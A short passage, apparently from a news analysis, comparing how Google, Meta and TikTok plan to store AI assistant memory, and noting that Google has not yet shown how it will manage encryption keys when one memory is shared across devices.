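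Google's plan is most distinctive in promising to carry one memory between glasses, phone, laptop and web. Meta's published steps concern a single user's glasses, and TikTok's example is a chatbot. To share a memory across devices, Google must get the key safely onto each new device and remove it from lost ones, and it hasn't yet shown how it will do either.
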